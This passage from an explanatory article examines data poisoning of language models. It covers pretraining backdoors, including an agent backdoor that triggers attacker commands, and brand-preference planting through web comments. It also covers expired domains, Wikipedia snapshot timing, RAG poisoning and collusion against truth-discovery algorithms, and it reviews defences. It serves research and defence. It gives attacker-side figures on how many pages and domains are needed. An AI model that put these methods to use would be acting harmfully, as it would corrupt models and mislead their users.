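Some earlier corpora did rely on people's choice of links. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. The developers treated a link as an endorsement, as HITS does, but only if it came from Reddit and other users approved. A spammer could have got a page into WebText with a few Reddit accounts instead of a link farm.

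OpenAI used these choices less directly for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that the developers trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. They then selected pages at random, favoring those with higher classifier scores. A page with score s, between 0 and 1, had a probability of 1/(2−s)⁹ of being kept, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. The developers wanted to keep a few unusual documents, but this also gave planted pages with very low scores a small chance of being kept.

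Meta used Wikipedia in a similar way for its first LLaMA model in 2023. It trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random web pages, and discarded pages that didn't resemble the cited ones. An editor who added a citation to Wikipedia might have changed the classifier's training examples very slightly, but a planted page could pass the filter without being cited if its text was similar to that of cited pages.

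Like TrustRank, the classifiers used to filter web pages for GPT-3 and LLaMA start from sources that people trust. But TrustRank spreads trust along links, while the classifiers extend it to any page with similar text, which anyone can write.

### The HITS model and the real pipeline

The theory and experiments with HITS describe a different system from the one that collects training data:

| | HITS | Common Crawl and the filters |
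|---|---|---|
| Graph | A few thousand pages found for one query | About 120 million domains, on all topics |
| What gets a rank | Pages | Domains, with scores for pages derived from them |
| What the rank decides | The order of the results | Which pages the crawler finds and how many it takes |
| Limits per site | None in the basic version | On URLs, hosts and subdomains |
| Random choice | None | In collecting candidate URLs |
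| Near-identical pages | Each one's links count in full | Many pipelines keep only one |

Suppose someone puts the 6-by-6 link farm on the web to get its pages into a corpus. If all twelve pages are on one domain, the 36 links have no effect on its rank, because Common Crawl merges all of a domain's hosts before ranking it. If each page has its own domain, the links give each target a harmonic centrality of only 6, while a domain that the well-connected part of the web can reach has a score in the millions.

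With such low scores, the twelve domains would probably get the minimum allowance of 1,000 URLs each, the same as twelve new domains with no links between them. The dense linking that produces high HITS scores therefore doesn't get the farm any more pages.

The crawler also has to find the farm. Common Crawl can use a site's sitemap, but only if the crawler visits the site. Of the discovery methods it describes, only the occasional lists of URLs donated by outsiders could find a group of new domains that nothing else links to. One link from a crawled page is enough, unless it carries the "nofollow" label that many sites put on links in comments. Common Crawl respects that label. Once the crawler has followed the outside link, it can reach the rest of the farm through the farm's internal links. If the outside link comes from the well-connected part of the web, it also greatly raises the farm's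 harmonic centrality.

Common Crawl ranks domains without a query, so an attacker who raises a domain's rank benefits across all its pages, whereas they would have to manipulate HITS scores again for every topic. But the domain has to compete with every other domain on the web, so a link farm about kettles can't rank highly just by dominating a small set of pages about kettles.

### What AI companies don't disclose

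These documents cover Common Crawl and corpora whose developers chose to explain their work. Burns cites a 2024 report by the Mozilla Foundation, which found that 64% of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl. But the companies behind the leading chatbots also run their own crawlers. They have published little about how those crawlers choose pages, what limits apply to each site, or how they filter the results.

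Search companies have long been similarly secretive. Cui and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Google was crawling 20 billion pages a day in 2012, but that little was known about how commercial search engines set their crawling priorities.

Even less is public about the search indexes that chatbots use to answer questions. HITS scores would be easier to add there than to a crawl, because a search engine already has a query and a list of results from which to build a base set. The companies haven't said whether they compute anything similar, or how heavily their systems weigh links when choosing pages for a model to read.

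## Measurements and training experiments: planted text in pretraining corpora

An attacker who wants to plant text in a pretraining corpus probably needs little link authority. In one large experiment, 250 documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault, regardless of the model's size. Common Crawl's limits for 2022 allowed even an unknown domain 1,000 URLs. Links help a crawler find planted pages, but an attacker can also add text to pages that Common Crawl already visits. The filters that later remove most of the crawled text don't use links. Changing a model's opinions is harder than planting a hidden fault, because later training undoes much of the effect.

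### How much text a backdoor needs

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. Under this assumption, the largest models should be the hardest to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker must plant more pages.

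Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this reasoning fails for a simple backdoor. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

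The attack counted as a success if perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 planted documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

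They got a similar result with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They added it to a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and the share made little difference.

These experiments leave out the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a smaller test, the researchers trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the language switching almost disappeared. But those examples directly contradict the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know about it would have no reason to include them.

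In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor through the whole training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to train them as agents that work in a computer's command line. The backdoor makes an agent issue an attacker's command when the trigger appears.

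When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 100 million tokens, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The two smaller agents did so for 51.9% and 13.1%. With a second kind of trigger, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. Poisoning still had some effect on that agent at 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens.

So a larger model offers no protection here either, and the choice of trigger matters a lot. Fine-tuning experiments also show a threshold that depends on the setup. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough to teach a model to answer someone called Michael in German, but 400 were not.

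With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the effect once there was less than one poisoned example per batch (the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment). This can't be a general rule, because poisoning still worked when Souly and colleagues spread 250 poisoned documents through as many as 260 billion tokens, which must have left nearly all their batches clean.

The timing of the poisoned text may matter too. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text changes during training. Souly and colleagues saw little difference between three stages of one model's training, but they deliberately kept the learning rate the same at each stage.

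### How much text a preference needs

Someone who wants chatbots to warn people against a rival's kettles can't rely on a secret trigger. The planted claim has to compete with whatever else the model has learned about kettles.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports the closest test. It trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. It then measured how often, on new comparisons, each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text favoured the promoted company 51% to 57% of the time.

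The researchers tested the models again after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and conversations. These examples contained no planted text. The table shows the increase in preference for the promoted company, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size. The percentages in the headings are the planted share of pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
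|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after instruction tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Planting a hundred times as much text made almost no difference to what remained in the largest model. The researchers used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so a gap of two or three points may be due to chance.

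The results before tuning look different when one converts the shares into amounts of text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.001% means 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Models that got about the same number of planted tokens shifted by about the same amount, even when the shares differed tenfold:

| Planted tokens | Parameters | Planted share | Shift before tuning |
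|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

This fits the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. As a rough comparison between the two kinds of attack, the 420,000 tokens that produced a reliable gibberish backdoor would shift a preference by perhaps 11 to 16 points before tuning. A shift of nearly 20 points takes about six times as much text, and adding more text beyond that has little effect.

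Instruction tuning seems to affect the two kinds of attack differently. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived best in their largest model, while the planted preference survived worst in the larger models. One possible reason is that the tuning data never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor, whereas it does change how a model answers ordinary questions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

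The researchers also used famous companies, which the clean web text must have mentioned many times. A little-known kettle brand might be easier to damage because there would be fewer clean mentions to outweigh, but they didn't test this. Their largest model is also far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

### Comments on other people's pages

In all these experiments, the researchers put the planted text directly into the training data. An outsider has to get it there through the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment on someone else's page would arrive, by multiplying three rates:

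| Stage | Rate |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page then passes Dolma 3's filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

For the first rate, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025. They replaced comments in stored copies of pages with planted text, then processed the copies as Dolma 3's developers would. They posted nothing on real sites. In a separate test on their private copies of a blogging system, posted comments appeared in the extracted text.

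Of the pages that still contained the planted comment after extraction, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages left passed the quality classifier. Overall, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed all three filters, not far below the 7.2% for pages with their original comments, so passing depended mostly on the rest of the page. Using a language model to revise the comments over several rounds did not significantly improve survival.

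At a rate of 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus takes about 190,000 attempts. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts and consider this feasible with automated posting. They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. That comparison assumes the attacker reaches every page with comments.

The 190,000 attempts include pages with no comments, where nobody would try to post. Counting only pages with comments raises the chance of success to 4.0%. Other parts of the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. In a larger count of comment systems by the same researchers, only 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account, and the researchers couldn't see what moderators or spam filters would block. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already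 fetched, but a new comment has no effect until the crawler fetches the page again.

The planted comments were also much shorter than the documents in the backdoor experiment. They averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. Matching the documents' total of 420,000 tokens would take more than 8,000 such comments. It is not known whether 250 short comments could plant a backdoor.

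An attacker who plants text in a comment doesn't need authority of their own, because the comment benefits from the host page's place in the crawl. Common Crawl doesn't follow comment links labeled "nofollow", but the comment's text can enter a corpus without any link.

However, the researchers found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, because Common Crawl stores a page before the scripts that fetch the adverts run. Even when the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames whose text was not part of the page.

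Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, 65.3% of planted claims that one company was better than another survived, compared with about 1% of planted gibberish. Rewriting therefore protects much better against the kind of backdoor that needs only 250 documents than against an ordinary false claim.

### Pages built to poison AI

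Some people already publish pages meant to harm AI training, so researchers can check these estimates against real crawls. *Anti-AI in the Wild* follows three tools. Poison Fountain is a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to serve to AI crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* lists eight web addresses that members of Reddit communities had disclosed as serving such content. Common Crawl had stored generated pages from three of them in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026:

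| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's tarpit served the same few pages at many addresses, so deduplication would remove most of the copies. The researchers also found 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but left them out of the total because nobody had disclosed those sites in the Reddit posts.

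The other five addresses yielded nothing. One blocked AI crawlers, another generated its text in the visitor's browser, and a third returned only "too many requests" messages. A fourth served ordinary blog posts. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, an independent copy of Poison Fountain.

That last case is the most relevant to link authority. Tool developers ran all three captured sources, and Nepenthes had received a lot of press coverage, which usually brings links. The independent copy may have been missing because few pages linked to it. But this is a single case, and the researchers didn't measure how well linked any of the sites were.

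They then ran the tools' output through reconstructions of three corpus pipelines:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages stored by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary crawled pages did, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed failed a rule about how many words contain letters. That rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often, so the text was removed for its format rather than its errors. Three people checked a sample of 322 Poison Fountain documents and found at least one error in 68% of them.

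The quality classifier used for DCLM didn't catch the errors either. Applied directly, it passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. DCLM's overall survival rates are low because of all its steps combined. Its pipeline kept a larger share of the nonsense Nepenthes pages than of real documentation.

Code passed filtering even more easily. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a language model for programming, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. This assumes that somebody uploads Poison Fountain's code to public repositories, since the pipeline doesn't take code from web pages.

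The researchers searched two of the crawls in FineWeb, a published corpus, and found one planted Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls, so about one would be expected to survive at a rate of 3.0%. They didn't train a model on this text, and one nonsense page is unlikely to have changed anything.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

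The best-known earlier demonstration used expired domains instead of the crawler. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users must download the images themselves. If a domain on the list has expired, a new owner can serve different images from the same addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with more than 400 million images each. They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged requests for images but served none. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

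They also replaced 1,000 images per target in their own copy of one dataset and trained a model that matches images to text. In 60% of cases, the model gave the target image the wrong label they wanted. They looked for signs that anyone had used this method in a real attack and found none. The one domain that matched the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

These domains were valuable because they were on a list. An expired domain also keeps its links from other sites, and a link graph doesn't record a change of owner. A buyer would presumably inherit the domain's harmonic centrality, and with it a higher rank in Common Crawl, until those links disappeared. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers already buy expired domains to exploit such leftover trust, but they didn't study crawl ranks.

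Attackers can also plant text in Wikipedia, another trusted source. Developers train on snapshots of it, and volunteers often take more than a few minutes to undo a bad edit, so a snapshot can capture the edit before it is removed. The researchers could predict when the snapshot process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

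### What a higher rank would add

To see what link authority is worth to an attacker, one can compare the 250 documents with what Common Crawl would take from a domain it doesn't know. Suppose the planted text survives filtering as often as Poison Fountain's did, and the crawler takes the full 1,000 pages that the 2022 limits allowed:

| Filters | Survival rate | Pages needed for 250 documents | Unknown domains needed |
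|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 492 | 1 |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 1,923 | 2 |
| DCLM | 0.1% | 250,000 | 250 |

The last row is very uncertain, because 0.1% of the 968 texts tested is a single document. Still, the choice of filter changes the number of pages about 500-fold. A top-ranked domain, with its limit of 35 million URLs, could supply all the pages in any row, but a few extra domains could also supply those in the first two rows. Even under DCLM's filters, a high rank saves the attacker at most 249 registrations.

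A link farm's dense links don't help it plant text in a pretraining corpus. The 6-by-6 farm can capture HITS scores in a base set of thousands of pages, but only one or two of its twelve pages would remain after FineWeb's filters. Having many pages helps more. The spam cluster of October 2017 got 56 million pages into one crawl. If 0.1% of them passed the filters, 56,000 documents would remain, though deduplication would probably remove many of those.

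The crawler may take far less than its limit. Nepenthes generates endless pages, but Common Crawl captured only about 85 a month, perhaps because the tool is designed to respond slowly. At FineWeb's survival rate of 3.0%, six months of captures would leave about 15 documents, and reaching 250 would take more than eight years. Four of Poison Fountain's 14 stored documents were text and ten were code.

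A higher rank would help most with discovery, because Common Crawl only sometimes looks for new pages on low-ranking domains. The first link from a crawled page matters much more than the next thousand, because without it the crawl may include nothing from the site.

A better rank also raises the page limit, which only matters to someone who wants to plant thousands of pages on one domain. An attacker is more likely to want that many pages to instill a preference than to plant a simple backdoor. At 1,680 tokens per document, the 2.6 million tokens behind the larger shifts come to about 1,500 documents. At FineWeb's 13.0% survival rate, it takes nearly 12,000 crawled pages to end up with that many documents, or 12 unknown domains at their page limit.

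Repeated crawling of the same pages might also help an attacker, but only where developers keep copies from different crawls, as FineWeb's developers did. If Common Crawl fetched 25 planted pages in each of ten crawls, FineWeb could hold 250 copies but only 25 different texts. The backdoor experiment used 250 different texts, and a model might learn less from copies.

Once the filters have a page's text, the page's rank does not affect its quality score, so the same words get the same score on a new domain as on a famous one. An attacker therefore gains little from building more links than it takes to get the pages discovered.

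### Defences

Because the filters assess text by its form, several of the proposed defences rely on its source instead. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests removing comments before training, or filtering them separately from the rest of the page. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare a page with earlier captures to spot new comments. Site owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Removing all comments would be the simplest measure, but a lot of honest discussion would be lost.

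*Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends watching the communities that build poisoning tools, because their posts led to all three captured sources. This works only for people who announce what they are doing. For other text, the researchers recommend checking the content, for example whether a program runs correctly or a factual claim is true. Doing that for billions of documents would be much more expensive than the current filters.

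For datasets that list web addresses, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted this. But harmless changes to a file also break the match. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes.

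One suggested defence for Wikipedia is to take snapshots in random order. Another is to wait before finalising them, so that volunteers can undo bad edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

They have no comparable solution for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with, no editor who reviews changes, and no normal amount by which a page should change. They mention the option of trusting content only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then need many sites, which a link farm already has. The rule would have to count independent owners, the same difficulty search engines faced when they counted links.

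The remaining defences apply during or after training. Souly and colleagues suggest looking for backdoors in finished models, and their results indicate that further training on clean data can weaken some backdoors. Standard tests of ability are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on a set of these tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

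## Experiments with retrieval systems: planted passages and computed source trust

Planting text for a retrieval system takes far fewer documents than planting it for training. In one experiment, five planted passages per question were nearly always enough to change a model's answer. The system chose passages only by their text, so links had no effect. Many methods for estimating which sources to trust have the same weakness as HITS, because they treat agreement between sources as evidence of reliability. One of these methods is HITS itself, applied to sources and claims instead of pages.

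### Five passages among millions

A typical research RAG system converts the question and every passage in its database into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then gives the language model the few passages closest to the question. A passage is equally close whether it comes from a famous site or an unknown one.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how easily an outsider can exploit this. They took 100 questions from each of three collections, chose a wrong answer to each question, and added five passages per question to a database of millions of passages. Each planted passage had to resemble the question closely enough for the system to find it, and it had to lead a model to the chosen wrong answer when the model read only that passage. In the version below, the attacker could not see the database or use the retriever or the model,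 Google's PaLM 2.

| Collection | Passages in the database | Planted share of the passages retrieved | Model gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 91% |

The millions of honest passages hardly mattered because the system gave the model only five passages per question, and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually received no others. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) finds that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones among those retrieved.

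Both conditions were necessary. When Zou and colleagues planted false passages without fitting them to the question, those passages made up only 48% of what the system retrieved for Natural Questions, and the attack's success rate fell to 69%. Passages that matched the question but contained no false answer filled all five places, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time.

The 6-by-6 link farm from the earlier sections has enough pages for two such questions. Its 36 links would make no difference.

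### Copies and rewordings

A system that reads more passages gives honest sources a better chance. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) tested a system that reads ten. For each of 2,982 questions, they planted six passages of about 100 words each in a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Across five models and two retrieval methods, the models gave the planted answer 15% to 22% of the time, compared with about 1% before the attack.

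That is far below the rates in *PoisonedRAG*, but it doesn't show that models have become harder to fool. Lee and Kim counted only exact matches with the planted answer, while Zou and colleagues accepted any reply that contained it. The models Lee and Kim tested were also weaker at the task, answering only 28% to 47% of the questions correctly without any planted text.

Lee and Kim made a more useful comparison, between six near-identical planted passages and six that made the same claim in different words. They tested Qwen2.5 72B on 500 questions, with the ten passages fixed in advance: six planted ones, two that supported the right answer and two fillers.

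| Model's answer | Six copies | Six rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Planted | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Declined to answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Wrong in some other way | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Copies did slightly more damage to accuracy, but they seldom produced the answer the attacker wanted. Rewordings did so nearly six times as often.

Reworded passages are also harder to filter out than copies. A filter that looks for shared words caught every group of copies but none of the reworded groups. A filter that compares meanings caught 85.8% of the reworded groups at one setting, but it also flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic, because such passages are bound to resemble each other. A looser setting caught 98.6% of the reworded groups and flagged 12.1% of the honest pairs.

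Several defences have this problem or a related one. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes four of them as rivals to its own method. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by similarity of meaning, so it presumably faces the same trade-off. AstuteRAG has the model write out relevant information from its training and compare this with the passages, which can't help with a kettle that went on sale after that training. InstructRAG has the model explain how the claims in the passages support an answer.

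ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other. If six planted passages agree and two honest ones contradict them, that rule keeps the planted ones unless it gives the honest ones extra weight. A defence that counts agreement also needs to check whether the agreeing sources are independent.

### Whether a trusted name helps

A model could also weigh the sources themselves. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, with each fact presented in a small table. They measured how much attributing the tables to invented sources shifted a model's choice between the two answers.

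All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a higher stated circulation and accounts with more followers. Circulation and follower counts are the closest this experiment comes to link authority. An academic title or an older age made only a small difference.

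These cues are words, so a planted page can include them. The models could not check an invented newspaper's circulation. A source label is more trustworthy if the search system supplies it, for example from the page's real domain, than if it comes from the page's text.

Repetition mattered more than the name. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media accounts, the type of source the models trusted least, and presented the accounts' claim in three ways:

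| Support for the accounts' claim | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 33.9 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, they all kept the government's claim. Adding a second source without repeating the text had little effect, while a second copy of the text from the same source had almost as much effect as a copy from a new source.

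This seems to conflict with Lee and Kim's finding that copies rarely win, but the two tests allowed different responses. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two answers, so a model that moved away from the government's answer could only move to the other one. In Lee and Kim's test, a model could also decline to answer or give a third answer, and models mostly did one of these when given copies.

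Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also instructed it to consider credibility. When a government source competed with a repeated claim that had no source, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

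Simply asking a model how trustworthy its sources are may achieve little. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model judged the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents and then revised its answers. Its score on a truthfulness test rose from 85.03 to 85.19. Nobody had planted text in those documents, so there may have been little to correct.

### Sources as hubs, claims as authorities

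A system can estimate a source's reliability from its claims rather than its name. Researchers call this truth discovery, though *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) lists other names, including data fusion and knowledge fusion. The methods start with many sources that give different answers to the same questions. They treat a source as reliable if its claims are believable, and a claim as believable if reliable sources make it.

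Pasternack and Roth (2010), in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*, include a method called Sums, which alternates two rules:

- trust(s) = the sum of belief(c) over all claims c that source s makes
- belief(c) = the sum of trust(s) over all sources s that make claim c

Sums uses the HITS rules, and Pasternack and Roth present it as an adaptation of Kleinberg's algorithm. In a graph with an arrow from each source to each of its claims, a source's trust is its hub score and a claim's belief is its authority score. Pasternack and Roth rescale by the highest score instead of the total, which doesn't affect the order. Every claim starts with a belief of 0.5, and after 20 rounds the method picks the claim with the highest belief on each question.

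Pasternack and Roth, in *Generalized Fact-Finding*, describe the whole class of methods that includes Sums as analogous to Hubs and Authorities, another name for HITS. Other methods in the class change how a source's trust depends on its claims. Average·Log, for example, multiplies the average belief in a source's claims by the logarithm of the number of claims.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Majority vote | Sums | Average·Log |
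|---|---|---|---|
| City populations, from Wikipedia edits | 81.5% | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| City populations, simulated sources | 73.5% | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Birth and death dates, from Wikipedia edits | 89.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| British spellings | 13.5% | 9.4% | 10.2% |

Sums clearly beat a majority vote only on the simulated data, where each source had its own level of accuracy and the false claims were spread over several wrong answers. On Wikipedia, the two performed about the same.

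In the spelling test, most writers used American spellings, but the researchers counted the British ones as correct. Sums did even worse than a vote, because writers who agreed with the American majority gained trust, which then strengthened the majority. HITS produced a very similar result for "abortion", where the top pages all came from one side of the debate.

### Five colluding sources against ten honest ones

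Pasternack and Roth didn't test colluding sources, but the eigenvalue rule for HITS shows what effect they would have. Suppose a hundred honest sites each correctly answer six of 60 questions about kettles, with the answers spread evenly so that ten sites support each correct one. Another five sites all make the same 13 false claims and no true ones.

| | Honest group | Colluding group |
|---|---|---|
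| Sources | 100 | 5 |
| Claims per source | 6 | 13 |
| Sources per claim | 10 | 5 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 6 × 10 = 60 | 13 × 5 = 65 |
| Belief in each claim after round 1 | 30 | 32.5 |
| Belief in each claim after round 2 | 1,800 | 2,112.5 |

On each disputed question, ten sites support the truth and five support the lie, so a majority vote gets it right. Sums picks the lie from the first round on, and after 20 rounds, belief in the lie is about five times as high as belief in the truth.

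Only one of the 13 claims has to be a lie that matters. The other twelve can be harmless invented details on questions that no other site answers. Three sites with 21 shared claims would also win, since 3 × 21 = 63. The group can increase its eigenvalue just by adding sentences, without the extra pages that a bigger link farm needs.

An attacker with a single site can do even better by copying the correct answers to 59 of the 60 questions and giving a false answer to the last. This is the same trick as page F's list of good pages. After the first round, the false and correct answers to the last question both have a belief of 30. After the second, the false answer has 3,570 and the correct answer has 3,300. In the limit, the false answer stays about 9% ahead, although ten honest sites contradict it.

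The problem is that Sums rewards a source for making many claims. This site answers ten times as many questions as an honest one, so it receives about ten times the trust.

Average·Log largely fixes this case. The logarithm of 60 is only 2.3 times the logarithm of 6, so the lie ends up with less than a quarter as much belief as the correct answer. But the method only makes collusion harder. A group's belief now grows each round by a factor equal to the number of sources per claim times the logarithm of the number of claims per source. This factor is 17.9 for the honest group and 12.8 for the five colluders. If the colluders raise their shared claims from 13 to 37, their factor rises to 18.1 and they win again.

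*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) analyses four other truth discovery methods: TruthFinder, CRH, CATD and ACCU. Each gives every source a weight of at least zero and picks the answer with the highest total weight. The paper finds that in all four, adding colluders increases support for their answer. CRH has a small margin of safety against a single fake source but none against a group. In ACCU, an extra supporter helps a false answer as long as the method's estimate of that source's accuracy is better than random guessing.

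### Reliability estimated from agreement in RAG

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brought this approach to language models. Their system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and has the model answer from that source alone. Before anyone uses the system, it estimates how reliable each source is:

1. Ask a set of test questions of every source, and start with equal weights.
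2. For each question, take the answer with the most weight behind it as correct.
3. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match. Its new weight is the number of sources times its reliability, minus one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the weights settle.

RA-RAG doesn't require anyone to check facts by hand. To answer a user's question, it goes through the sources from most to least reliable, selects the first four that have relevant information, and takes a weighted vote among them.

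In the hardest test, there were nine sources. Good ones gave correct information 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. Each source covered 60% of the questions. The accuracies below are for Natural Questions with the model Llama 3 8B:

| Bad sources out of nine | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
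| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

With seven bad sources, RA-RAG still found the two good ones and did as well as a system that had that information from the start. This worked because the bad sources weren't coordinated. When one gave a wrong answer to a question, that answer was picked at random from nine, so two bad sources seldom gave the same wrong answer, while two good sources nearly always agreed.

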